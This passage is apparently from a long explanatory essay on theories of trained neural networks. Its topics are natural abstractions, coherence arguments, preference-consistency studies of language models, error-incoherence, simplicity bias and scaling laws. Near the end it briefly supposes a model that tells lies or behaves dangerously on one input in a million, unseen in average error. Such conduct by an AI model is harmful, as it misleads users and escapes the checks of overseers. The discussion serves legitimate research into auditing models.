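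Wentworth replies that space and time supply the right parts. A camera or an eye receives information from one small region at a time and doesn't mix the states of distant regions. The discussion under *Natural latents the math* makes the same point about any mind whose sensors have a location. This seems a good answer for gears and gases, but it is less helpful for concepts like inflation or a grammatical subject, because the relevant parts may be prices or sentences, not regions of space. Jenner also doubted that this answer ruled out descriptions like the midpoint and distance, which seem reasonable.

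Chan and colleagues also objected that several of Wentworth's theorems describe what happens at infinite distance, while useful abstractions apply over limited distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorem largely avoids this problem because it works for any two parts and has explicit error limits. But we still have to decide which parts to compare, and nobody has shown whether abstractions fall into distinct levels or blend into each other as the distance grows.

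A natural latent may exist without a network learning it, and this is the largest gap in the argument. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds to converge on natural latents for two reasons. A natural latent is the smallest variable that makes the parts independent, so a mind that can pass on only limited information should tend to keep it. It is also the largest variable that we can recover from each part alone, so a mind that must cope with missing information should tend to track it. Both arguments are plausible, but neither proves that gradient descent will find natural latents. The Othello networks suggest that what a network learns also depends on what its task rewards.

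Wentworth's 2021 plan was to compute the abstractions in a simulated world, train different kinds of mind there and see what they learned. Almost two years later, Chan and colleagues complained that there had been no major experiments. Wentworth said he had run some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that he wanted to find the right definitions before trying to produce impressive evidence. The online survey entry *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of only one to ten full-time people work on the subject. The lack of large experiments is therefore not much evidence against the hypothesis.

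The hypothesis that the world supplies natural abstractions is hard to judge because, when two minds turn out to have different concepts, a defender can always reply that those concepts weren't natural. To rule out this reply, researchers would have to compute the natural latents of an environment before looking inside the networks. The similarities between language and image networks are encouraging, but nobody used this method to choose the shared categories in advance.

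### Do values have summaries too?

Wentworth's interest in abstractions comes partly from a problem about values. People care about trees, music and other people, not about the positions of atoms. If these concepts are natural, an AI should learn something close to them, and we could specify them precisely. But this applies only to the *inputs* to human values. Two people can agree about what a tree is and still disagree about whether to cut it down to build a house.

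Chan and colleagues say that in an "especially fortunate world", human values would be natural abstractions too. To test the two conditions on an example, suppose we split everything people have written about right and wrong into two halves. Either half would show that most people disapprove of cruelty, so some facts about values satisfy redundancy. Mediation is much harder to satisfy, because the latent would have to explain everything the halves have in common, including their language, their factual mistakes and the customs of the time. A natural latent of moral writing would therefore contain much besides values, and the definition doesn't separate the values from the rest.

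People also care about things that ordinary observations don't settle, such as whether a friend's affection is sincere. Two minds could agree on every prediction about what the friend will do and say and still disagree about whether the affection is sincere. The translation theorem would not apply here, because it covers only latents that the observations nearly determine.

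## Does cognition become more orderly as it becomes more capable?

Ngo doubted that we can learn much about real AI systems from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. But real systems might move closer to the ideal as they improve. A theory of ideal reasoning could then describe future systems fairly well, even if today's networks are messy. The usual reason to expect this is that training, evolution and the market all select for performance, and perhaps only an orderly mind can perform very well.

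A mind can be orderly in its choices, in what it knows about the world, or in its internal machinery. A compact theory of a trained network needs orderly machinery, but most of the arguments and evidence concern choices and knowledge.

### Paying to go in circles

An ideal agent such as AIXI picks the action with the highest *expected utility*. Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to you, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. A coin toss that wins you an orange on heads and three plums on tails has an expected utility of (2 + 1.5)/2 = 1.75, so it is worth giving up an apple to play.

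*Coherence arguments* are meant to show that agents who don't choose in this way harm themselves by their own standards. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by Yudkowsky, describes a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The waiter then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free, and the customer accepts each time. The customer is back to mushroom with one penny less, and the waiter can start over. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

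No utilities fit these preferences, because onion would have to score higher than pineapple, pineapple higher than mushroom, and mushroom higher than onion. A customer with any consistent ranking would have kept the penny, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one consistent ranking over another.

Maximising expected utility requires more than avoiding circular preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions. *Transitivity* means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Completeness* means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. *Independence* means that an agent who prefers A to B still does when both are mixed with the same chance of a third option. *Continuity* means, roughly, that no outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest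 chance of it outweighs everything else. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers a money pump against violations of each condition.

People who apply this to AI add that a highly capable system wouldn't let anyone exploit it so easily, so it would behave as if it maximised expected utility. Yudkowsky stresses the "as if". A hospital administrator who saves as many lives as possible on a fixed budget will act as if each life had a consistent price, say $500,000. But the administrator may never think of a number, and may just rearrange the spending until no change seems likely to save more lives. So even if the argument succeeds, we can infer little from it about how the system works internally.

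### Preferences about what?

The money pump works only if the customer cares about nothing but pizza and pennies. If the customer also enjoys swapping slices, the penny bought something worth having. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits Shah with the general point that, whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact course of events above all others, so the agent counts as maximising it. This is true even of a robot that twitches at random. Coherence therefore rules out no behaviour until we say what the agent has preferences about.

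Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments still matter. This seems right when people train a system to produce particular results, such as profit or working software, because they have fixed what counts as a loss. A company that trains an AI to make money will notice when it loses even small amounts. But much of the pressure then comes from the company's choice of goal, which the theorem doesn't supply.

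The philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. He points out that the theorem about the four conditions doesn't involve exploitation, and that money-pump arguments need further assumptions. He mainly challenges completeness. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If you still can't choose, you have a *preferential gap*.

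A trader could try to exploit the gap by swapping the album for your egg and a dollar, then swapping the egg alone for the album, leaving you a dollar poorer. But you can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Thornley shows that, for an agent that can foresee the trades and has no circular preferences, this policy never requires acting against a preference. Such an agent can avoid these money pumps without maximising expected utility. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they are much weaker too.

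An agent with gaps may still have a compact theory. Wentworth's account of selection theorems mentions an argument that agents with internal memory should behave like a committee whose members each have their own utility function. The committee avoids a strategy if another would be better for some members and worse for none. A theory with three utility functions is only a little longer than a theory with one.

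### From performance to structure

*Selection theorems* describe what kind of agent will result when evolution, training or a market rewards performance in a broad class of environments. Wentworth proposed them as a research programme in *Selection Theorems*. Coherence results show that some strategies lose to others, so they fit into this programme only if we add that selection will find the better strategies and keep them.

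People often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a much stronger result and points out that the "model" in the 1970 theorem can be a rule that prescribes the same action in every situation.

The agent's world has a finite number of states. The agent always observes which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

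An agent is general enough for the theorem if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.2, for example, it must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal the best agent achieves 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or whether its preferences are coherent.

They prove that such an agent's choices reveal approximately how likely each action is to lead to each next state. These probabilities are a *world model*, because anyone who has them can simulate the world.

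For example, suppose that a stiff door opens on 70% of a robot's pushes, and we want to learn this figure by watching the robot without seeing the door. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can make ten attempts in which the door opens at most r times, or ten in which the door opens more than r times, and its early actions reveal which it is trying to do. When r is 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a perfect robot picks that option. When r is 7, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot switches. A switch at 7 is possible only if the door opens on between about 64% and 74% of pushes. With 1,000 attempts instead of ten, the switch would reveal the figure to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

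An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so its choices reveal less. If P is the true probability and P̂ our estimate, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

An agent with δ = 0.5 is only guaranteed to succeed at least half as often as the best agent. For the door, the error is at most 0.09 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and 0.009 at depth 10,001. So an agent that pursues very long goals with even moderate success must have an accurate model, though it can still be ignorant of rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the bound at depth 101 is 20 in 10,000, so the agent may know practically nothing about it.

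Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. They need to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot infer useful bounds on the probabilities from these agents' choices.

They also tested a version of the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still fairly accurate. Its average error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents, and to agents that can't see the whole state of the world or that choose partly at random.

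This is the best theorem we have for the view that competence requires some kind of order, but it shows order only in what the agent knows. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's choices contain a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, and so would a good enough bag of heuristics.

The world model can also be very long, with up to 2,000 probabilities in the 20-state world. A short law may generate all of them, as Newton's law generates orbits, but the theorem doesn't require the agent to have found that law. For example, the network that predicted planetary motion almost perfectly hadn't learned the law of gravity.

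### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices become more coherent as the models become more capable. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. If a model chose by tossing a fair coin for each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, with the model preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

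They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model picks x about 76% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

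However, we can often find a utility function that roughly fits a fixed set of choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model that chooses an outcome over some alternative should choose an improved version at least as often. Otherwise it prefers the improved version to the original, the original to the alternative, and the alternative to the improved version, so its preferences again form a circle.

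When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. But when Ajayi and colleagues had them compare each of the seven versions with an outside alternative, the rate at which they chose the version rose with its quality without a dip in only about 60% of cases. This test is strict, since even a fall from 50% to 48% counts as a failure, and most of the curves came close to a steady rise. The models therefore generally prefer better versions, but their preferences aren't fully consistent.

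Larger models didn't reliably do better. Without written reasoning, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models passed 25% of the time, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. With reasoning, they passed 58%, 74% and 59%. Three models are too few to establish a trend, especially since developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

The preferences also depend on what the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of the outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. In a related test that ranked countries, the most capable model was the most sensitive to context and the smallest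 was the least.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these preferences motivate the models. After confirming that seven models rank outcomes consistently, they told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. When the model had ranked that outcome highly, other models judging blind preferred the work 51% of the time, no better than chance. A plain instruction to try hard raised the figure to 77%. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highest. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly finds that preferences inferred from models' decisions under uncertainty predict their actions much better than their stated preferences do.

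### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. They asked whether models fail in the same way each time, as a system with the wrong goal might, or in a different way each time. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an error-incoherence of 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time has an error-incoherence of 1, because its average is right. A model that alternates between 10 and 14 has a squared bias of 4 and a variance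 of 4, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues used a version of this formula for probabilities on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. They also tested models on repairing software and on questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They usually answered each question at least 30 times.

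Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning on every kind of task where they measured it. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that the main experiment, which groups questions by how much reasoning they prompted, doesn't establish the study's conclusion. Questions that prompt long reasoning are usually harder, for example, and difficulty alone could make the answers vary more. But Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question, and the long ones had clearly higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate. Differences between questions can't explain this, but a model may reason for longer because that attempt has already gone wrong.

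The effect of model size depended on the task. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. Among small networks trained to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface, the larger ones made smaller errors. But their bias shrank faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

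Averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues note that an AI acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its actions and try again. They expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the study shifts from this technical measure to the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". In the discussion of that critique, someone who appears to be one of the study's authors agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The criticism of the word is fair. A student who guesses at random because they only want to leave the exam early has a clear goal but a high error-incoherence. A model that always says 9.11 is greater than 9.9 has an error-incoherence of 0 on that question,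 even though no goal explains the mistake.

### Do the findings conflict?

Mazeika and colleagues measured how well a model's preferences fit together, while Hägele and colleagues measured how much of its error is random. Both measures can rise at once. A beginner at archery may have a bad stance that sends every arrow to the left. After a coach corrects the stance, the remaining misses scatter around the bullseye. Almost all of the archer's error is now random, but their aim is closer to perfect. Similarly, a model's error-incoherence can rise as the model approaches the ideal, as long as its total error falls.

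Random errors still matter for long tasks. An agent that makes an irreversible slip on 1% of its steps has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one. Selection for success on long tasks should therefore favour agents that notice and correct their slips. Correcting slips would make their results more orderly, but they could do this with many separate checks rather than a general principle.

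Written reasoning made preferences more consistent, but long reasoning was associated with more random errors. These findings also seem to conflict, but a larger reasoning budget may help even though an unusually long attempt is a sign of trouble. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in all but one of them.

Mazeika et al. and Ajayi et al. both measured models' preferences but reached different conclusions about the effect of scale. This may be because consistency rises while models are still learning to understand the questions, then levels off. Mazeika et al. also found that the utilities of more capable models resemble each other, and suggested that overlapping training data is the cause. If so, much of the order comes from the training text rather than from pressure to be competent.

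Ajayi and colleagues' results by subject fit this explanation. Without written reasoning, models passed the test 68% of the time on outcomes about life and species, but only about 40% of the time on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree more in writing. Training discourages a model from contradicting itself about religion only if the contradiction lowers its score. A theory of ideal choice may therefore describe capable systems well on tasks where training penalises inconsistency, but much less well on other tasks.

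## Does a simple learning rule amount to a theory of what it produces?

If networks are orderly mainly where training rewards order, a compact theory of training might be enough. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws a similar conclusion from 70 years of AI research. Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, because this helped in the short run, while computing power was roughly fixed. But computing power kept getting exponentially cheaper, and general methods that could exploit it ended up working better by a large margin. Sutton also concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He thought researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and build in only methods that can discover this complexity.

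Sutton thus expects a simple account of learning but a complicated account of what a mind learns. *Scaling Hypothesis*, an online essay by Gwern Branwen, describes a strong version of the first idea, in which intelligence is "just" simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale.

The lesson about general methods has held up well, but it doesn't imply the claim about the contents of minds. Engineers can succeed with a general learning method without having a simple account of what it has learned, but such an account may still exist. For example, a general method trained the modular addition network, which turned out to use trigonometry.

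### A short program and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a better reason to expect what a network learns to be complicated. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand every line. But training produces millions of weights, and nobody can explain how they distinguish a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights themselves.

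They think this is because most of the information in the weights comes from the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No general principle implies these facts. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object and seem to store more than a megabyte of information about their own language.

Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have long tried to reduce Go to a few rules in instruction books, without much success. However many rules a player learns, others still matter. Since people can play Go and do many other things, Lillicrap and Kording expect a system with human-level abilities to be even harder to summarise than a Go program.

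Go also shows that a short description may not be useful. AlphaGo Zero's training recipe contained little besides the rules of the game, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is low. But we would have to repeat the whole training to get from the recipe to a single move, so the recipe doesn't help us understand how the network plays. Lillicrap and Kording want a description that people could grasp and use directly.

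Lillicrap and Kording apply the same argument to the brain. Human DNA contains at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of it is redundant. That is far too little to list the brain's connections, so the genes must specify how the brain grows and learns. They therefore advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns instead of how it works. The equivalent for a network is to study its architecture, objective and learning rule. They argue that people who know these can change them to solve new problems, whereas a finished set of weights is of little use outside its own task.

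People can follow a recipe for bread, and even improve it, without knowing why dough rises. Similarly, they can use and improve a learning rule without knowing why it works, which a theory of learning also has to explain.

### Why networks find simple functions

Large networks have more than enough weights to memorise their training examples, so they could fit these perfectly and still give nonsense answers to everything else. Classical statistics suggested that they would. Part of the reason they don't is that they tend to learn simple functions, a tendency researchers call *simplicity bias*. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) traced this bias to how weights correspond to functions. If we choose a network's weights at random, it is much more likely to compute any particular simple function than any particular complicated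 one.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks with seven inputs, each 0 or 1. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2^7 = 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how far a compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. Across 100 million random settings of the weights, the probability of getting a given function fell roughly as 2^(−K).

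This steep fall matters because complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so 2^80 times as many have a complexity of 100 as have a complexity of 20. But each function of complexity 100 is about 2^80 times less likely, so the network is about as likely to compute some function of complexity 20 as some function of complexity 100. If the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), the network would be 2^40, or about a trillion, times more likely to compute a function of complexity 100.

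Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training examples perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than guessing on the test. The networks did much better, as long as the function they had to learn was simple.

To test whether the bias was responsible, they weakened it by starting the same kind of network with larger random weights. The network with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on simple functions, although it still favoured the simplest ones by a factor of about 10^25 over the average function. Both networks did badly on very complicated functions. The experiment is strong evidence for the explanation, at least in small networks, because it varied the bias, which most earlier studies could not do.

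Simplicity bias leaves a lot unexplained. Mingard and colleagues distinguish why large networks generalise at all from why one generalises better than another, and their result addresses only the first question. Engineers mostly want to know which changes will improve a network that already works. Simon and colleagues add that theorists have characterised the bias precisely only in very specific settings, and don't know which measure of complexity is the right one.

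A simple function can also have a complicated mechanism. Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a network's outputs, not of its weights. The networks that learned to draw a skull produced almost the same picture as the Picbreeder network, but their internal structure was far messier.

The bias also can't make a network's function simpler than its data allow. When Mingard and colleagues rejected every function above a certain complexity, the networks typically couldn't fit even the training examples if the function to be learned was more complex than that limit. If Lillicrap and Kording are right about how much of our knowledge resembles our knowledge of balloons, even the simplest function that predicts human writing well has an extremely long description.

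### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues want a theory of the whole training process, and they give five kinds of evidence that one is emerging. First, theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. For example, they can show that a network without nonlinear steps learns the strongest patterns in its data before weaker ones. Second, networks become easier to analyse in the limit of infinitely many neurons per layer, much as physicists derive the ideal gas law by assuming infinitely many particles. Third, some coarse quantities, such as the average error, follow simple laws. Fourth, theorists have begun to explain settings that engineers used to find by trial and error. Fifth, networks with different designs and data have a surprising amount in common.

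The work on settings has had the clearest practical benefit. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider, so engineers would have to search for it again at every size, which is very expensive for the largest models. Theorists worked out how to rescale a network's starting weights and learning rates so that the best setting stays nearly constant as the network widens, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

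One of the best-understood results concerns *sharpness*. We can picture a network's error as a landscape, where each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the error. Gradient descent moves downhill, and sharpness measures how strongly the ground curves in its most curved direction. Researchers trained networks with three architectures to classify images, using all the training examples at every step. For each learning rate η, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. Theorists call this regime the *edge of stability*.

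A single weight x is enough to show where 2/η comes from. Suppose the error is sx²/2, where s is the sharpness. The slope is sx, so one step of gradient descent changes x to

x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25 and settles at the bottom. If s is 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so x goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25, overshooting further each time. The boundary is at s = 2/η, which is 20 here.

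Training becomes unstable when the sharpness passes 2/η, but it recovers because the sharpness varies from place to place. Imagine a valley whose walls get steeper as you walk along it. Let x be the distance from the valley floor and z the position along the valley, so that the error is s(z)x²/2, where s(z) is the sharpness. The slope in the z direction is then s′(z)x²/2. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so weights that bounce between the walls also drift towards the part of the valley where the walls are less steep. The drift is proportional to the square of the size of the bounces.

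Suppose the sharpness has slowly risen to 21. Each bounce is then 10% larger than the one before, so after 25 steps the bounces are about 11 times as large and the drift is more than 100 times as fast. The drift soon brings the sharpness below 20. The bounces then shrink, the drift fades, and the sharpness can start rising again.

Simon and colleagues report that theorists have extended this argument to real networks, and that the predicted paths of the weights closely match experiments. This is a good example of a compact theory of learning, because one short formula holds for networks with different designs. It is still incomplete, because nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. Theorists also haven't fully extended the results to the methods engineers normally use, which take a random batch of examples at each step and often adapt the step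 size for each weight.

### Is this the theory people wanted?

Some sceptics point out that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning became successful only recently, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. They accept that theorists are far from explaining large language models, but think that theories of small parts can be useful in the meantime. Other sceptics say we need a theory of data instead of a theory of learning, but Simon and colleagues think we need both.

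*Quick paper review* finds their case that there will be some theory more convincing than their case that it will be broad or useful. It says theorists have mostly explained facts that people already knew. It counts the rules for transferring settings between networks of different sizes as the main exception, but says engineers could have found these by experiment or with simple models. The reviewer later gave the theory of very wide networks more credit because it had made predictions that held up in practice.

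The review's objection about scope seems more serious. The objection is that learning mechanics offers "no hope" of understanding the algorithms that a particular network has learned, and so can't be used to audit that network. Simon and colleagues partly agree, since they expect their theory to be too low-level to explain by itself what the parts of a network mean. They add psychology to their comparison with physics and biology, to stand for the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals. Biologists rely on physics, but nobody has derived the habits of a particular animal from it.

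### How a thousand skills can add up to one law

The best-known regularities in deep learning are *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's error falls as its size, data or computing power increases. In the simplest form, the error is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of weights and α is a constant called the exponent. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia family of language models, leaving out the largest because it didn't fit the curve. With this exponent, a model ten times as large has about 17% less error.

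Michaud and colleagues showed that such a smooth curve could come from a long list of unrelated skills, so it need not mean that something simple is going on inside the network. They supposed that a network's knowledge consists of separate *quanta*, each a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill that the network either has or lacks. Some skills are useful more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.

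Suppose that each example requires one skill, and that the share of examples requiring the kth most common skill is

pₖ = C·k^(−(a+1))

where a is a positive constant and C makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that learning a skill removes the same amount of error, d, from every example that requires it. A network that has learned the first n skills still makes this extra error on all examples that require a later one. Its excess error, meaning the error that further skills could remove, is therefore

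d(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ dC ∫ k^(−(a+1)) dk = (dC/a)·n^(−a)

where the integral runs from n to infinity. The excess error is proportional to n^(−a), which is a power law like the ones researchers observe.

If a = 0.5, the most common skill accounts for 38% of examples and the hundredth for only 0.038%. A network with 100 skills lacks the skill required for about 7.6% of examples. With 10,000 skills, this falls to about 0.77%, so learning 100 times as many skills cuts the excess error tenfold.

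If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the number of skills a network can learn is proportional to its size, N, and the excess error falls as N^(−a). The error falls more slowly with data because rare skills appear in few examples. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the number of skills it learns from D examples is roughly proportional to D^(1/(a+1)), and the excess error falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). With a = 0.5, cutting the excess error to a tenth takes 100 times as many weights or 1,000 times as many examples.

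This derivation doesn't depend on what the skills are. If we replaced half of them with different skills that were needed equally often, the curve would stay the same. Similarly, an insurer can predict how many customers will crash their cars next year without knowing which ones or why. Michaud and colleagues compare their quanta to the simple agents in Minsky's society of mind. A mind could therefore follow a simple law even if Minsky was right that it contains thousands of unrelated mechanisms.

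### How the model has fared

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 tasks. Each input contained 100 binary digits and a label for one of the tasks. Each task had its own set of three digits, and the network had to say whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. The frequencies of the tasks followed a power law. Networks learned each task rather suddenly, at different points in training, but the average error fell smoothly at roughly the predicted rates. This confirms that many sudden jumps can produce a smooth curve. It doesn't show that language has the same structure, because the researchers had built it into the data.

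They then looked for skills in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and worked out how each weight would have to change to improve each prediction. When two predictions called for similar changes, they assumed the model used the same skill for both and grouped them together. One group consisted of predictions that continued numbered sequences. If the exponent of 0.083 comes from skills, group size should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. They measured an exponent of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

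Michaud and colleagues call this result encouraging but imprecise, and it is a weak test. A power of −1.24 would mean an exponent of 0.24, so making a model ten times as large would cut its error by 42% instead of 17%. In most groups, the predictions were also all of the same token. Word frequencies already fall roughly as the power −1 of their rank (Zipf's law), so a result near −1 might reflect vocabulary more than skills.

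Most tokens also became easier to predict gradually, over several model sizes, rather than all at once. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if most predictions use many skills. But they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces, and they grant that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

Later work has supported some parts of the model and changed others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses the mathematics of how randomly connected points form clusters to derive the power law in task frequencies, which the model had assumed. However, its results suggest that networks learn the skills gradually and in parallel. In some conditions, the error depends on how well the network can approximate its data in general rather than on how many tasks it has learned.

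*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the exponent for network size well, but usually predicts that error falls more slowly during training than it does. In the quantization model, the time needed to learn the nth skill is proportional to n^(a+1), so with a = 0.5 the hundredth skill takes 1,000 times as long as the first. In the alternative Domino model, it takes only 100 times as long if the training method adapts its step sizes. The Domino model seems to fit published scaling laws better. But if the frequencies of skills follow Zipf's law exactly, so that a = 0, both models wrongly predict that error will not fall as a power law as networks grow.

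Simon and colleagues, who include Michaud, list the quantization model as one of several candidate explanations of scaling laws, along with explanations based on the number of dimensions in the data or on overlapping features. They write that despite some recent progress, no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings from the data and the architecture. They consider this the decisive test. Until a theory passes it, we won't know why the error follows a simple law.

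If the quantization model is right, the list of skills must be very long. With an exponent of 0.083, halving the excess error would take about 4,200 times as many skills, and cutting it tenfold would take about a trillion times as many. Michaud and colleagues suggest that understanding a network would then reduce to listing these skills, which they call quanta, but the list would be too long for anyone to read, even though the law that describes it fits on one line.

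### What the error curve leaves out

Engineers can use scaling laws to predict how much a larger model will reduce the average error, and so whether it is worth the money. Predicting what the model will be able to do is much harder. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims that people often confuse. They argue that we can test whether error falls as a power of the amount of computation, but not whether new abilities emerge along the way, because nobody specifies which abilities will appear or when.

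The quantization model could in principle fill this gap. If a skill takes 1,000 examples to learn and is useful in one text out of 10 million, a network should acquire it after about 10 billion texts. To make such a forecast, researchers would need to know how often the skill is useful in the training data. They might be able to estimate this for translating a rare language, but it is hard to see how they could estimate it for a skill like planning a long project.

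Even with a complete list of a model's skills, we could not predict how it will use them. A model that can write a convincing lie may or may not tell one. We can't predict this from the model's average error either. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one input in a million, and that this adds 10 units of error each time. The average error would rise by only 0.00001 units, too little to notice on a scaling curve. A safe model and an unsafe one could therefore have practically the same average error and follow the same scaling law.

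Lillicrap and Kording made the related point that a few coarse properties may not explain brains as they do gases. A gas can be explained this way because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and shaped by everything that has happened to the animal since birth. Two skills that are needed equally often are as interchangeable as atoms for predicting the average error, but it matters a great deal for predicting behaviour whether the skill is writing recipes or writing computer viruses.

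Imbue's *Learning mechanics*, which announced the work of Simon and colleagues, acknowledges that no unified framework explains what trained networks will do. The theory might eventually come closer to explaining this by incorporating the structure of the data. A commenter on *Quick paper review* thinks theorists should concentrate on data because today's theory is hard to connect to the most advanced models. Theorists have made some progress where the data are simple. For modular addition, they have begun to explain why training leads networks to the trigonometric method, so the theory there covers both the training procedure and what it produces. To do the same for a language model, they would need a theory of the text it learns from.

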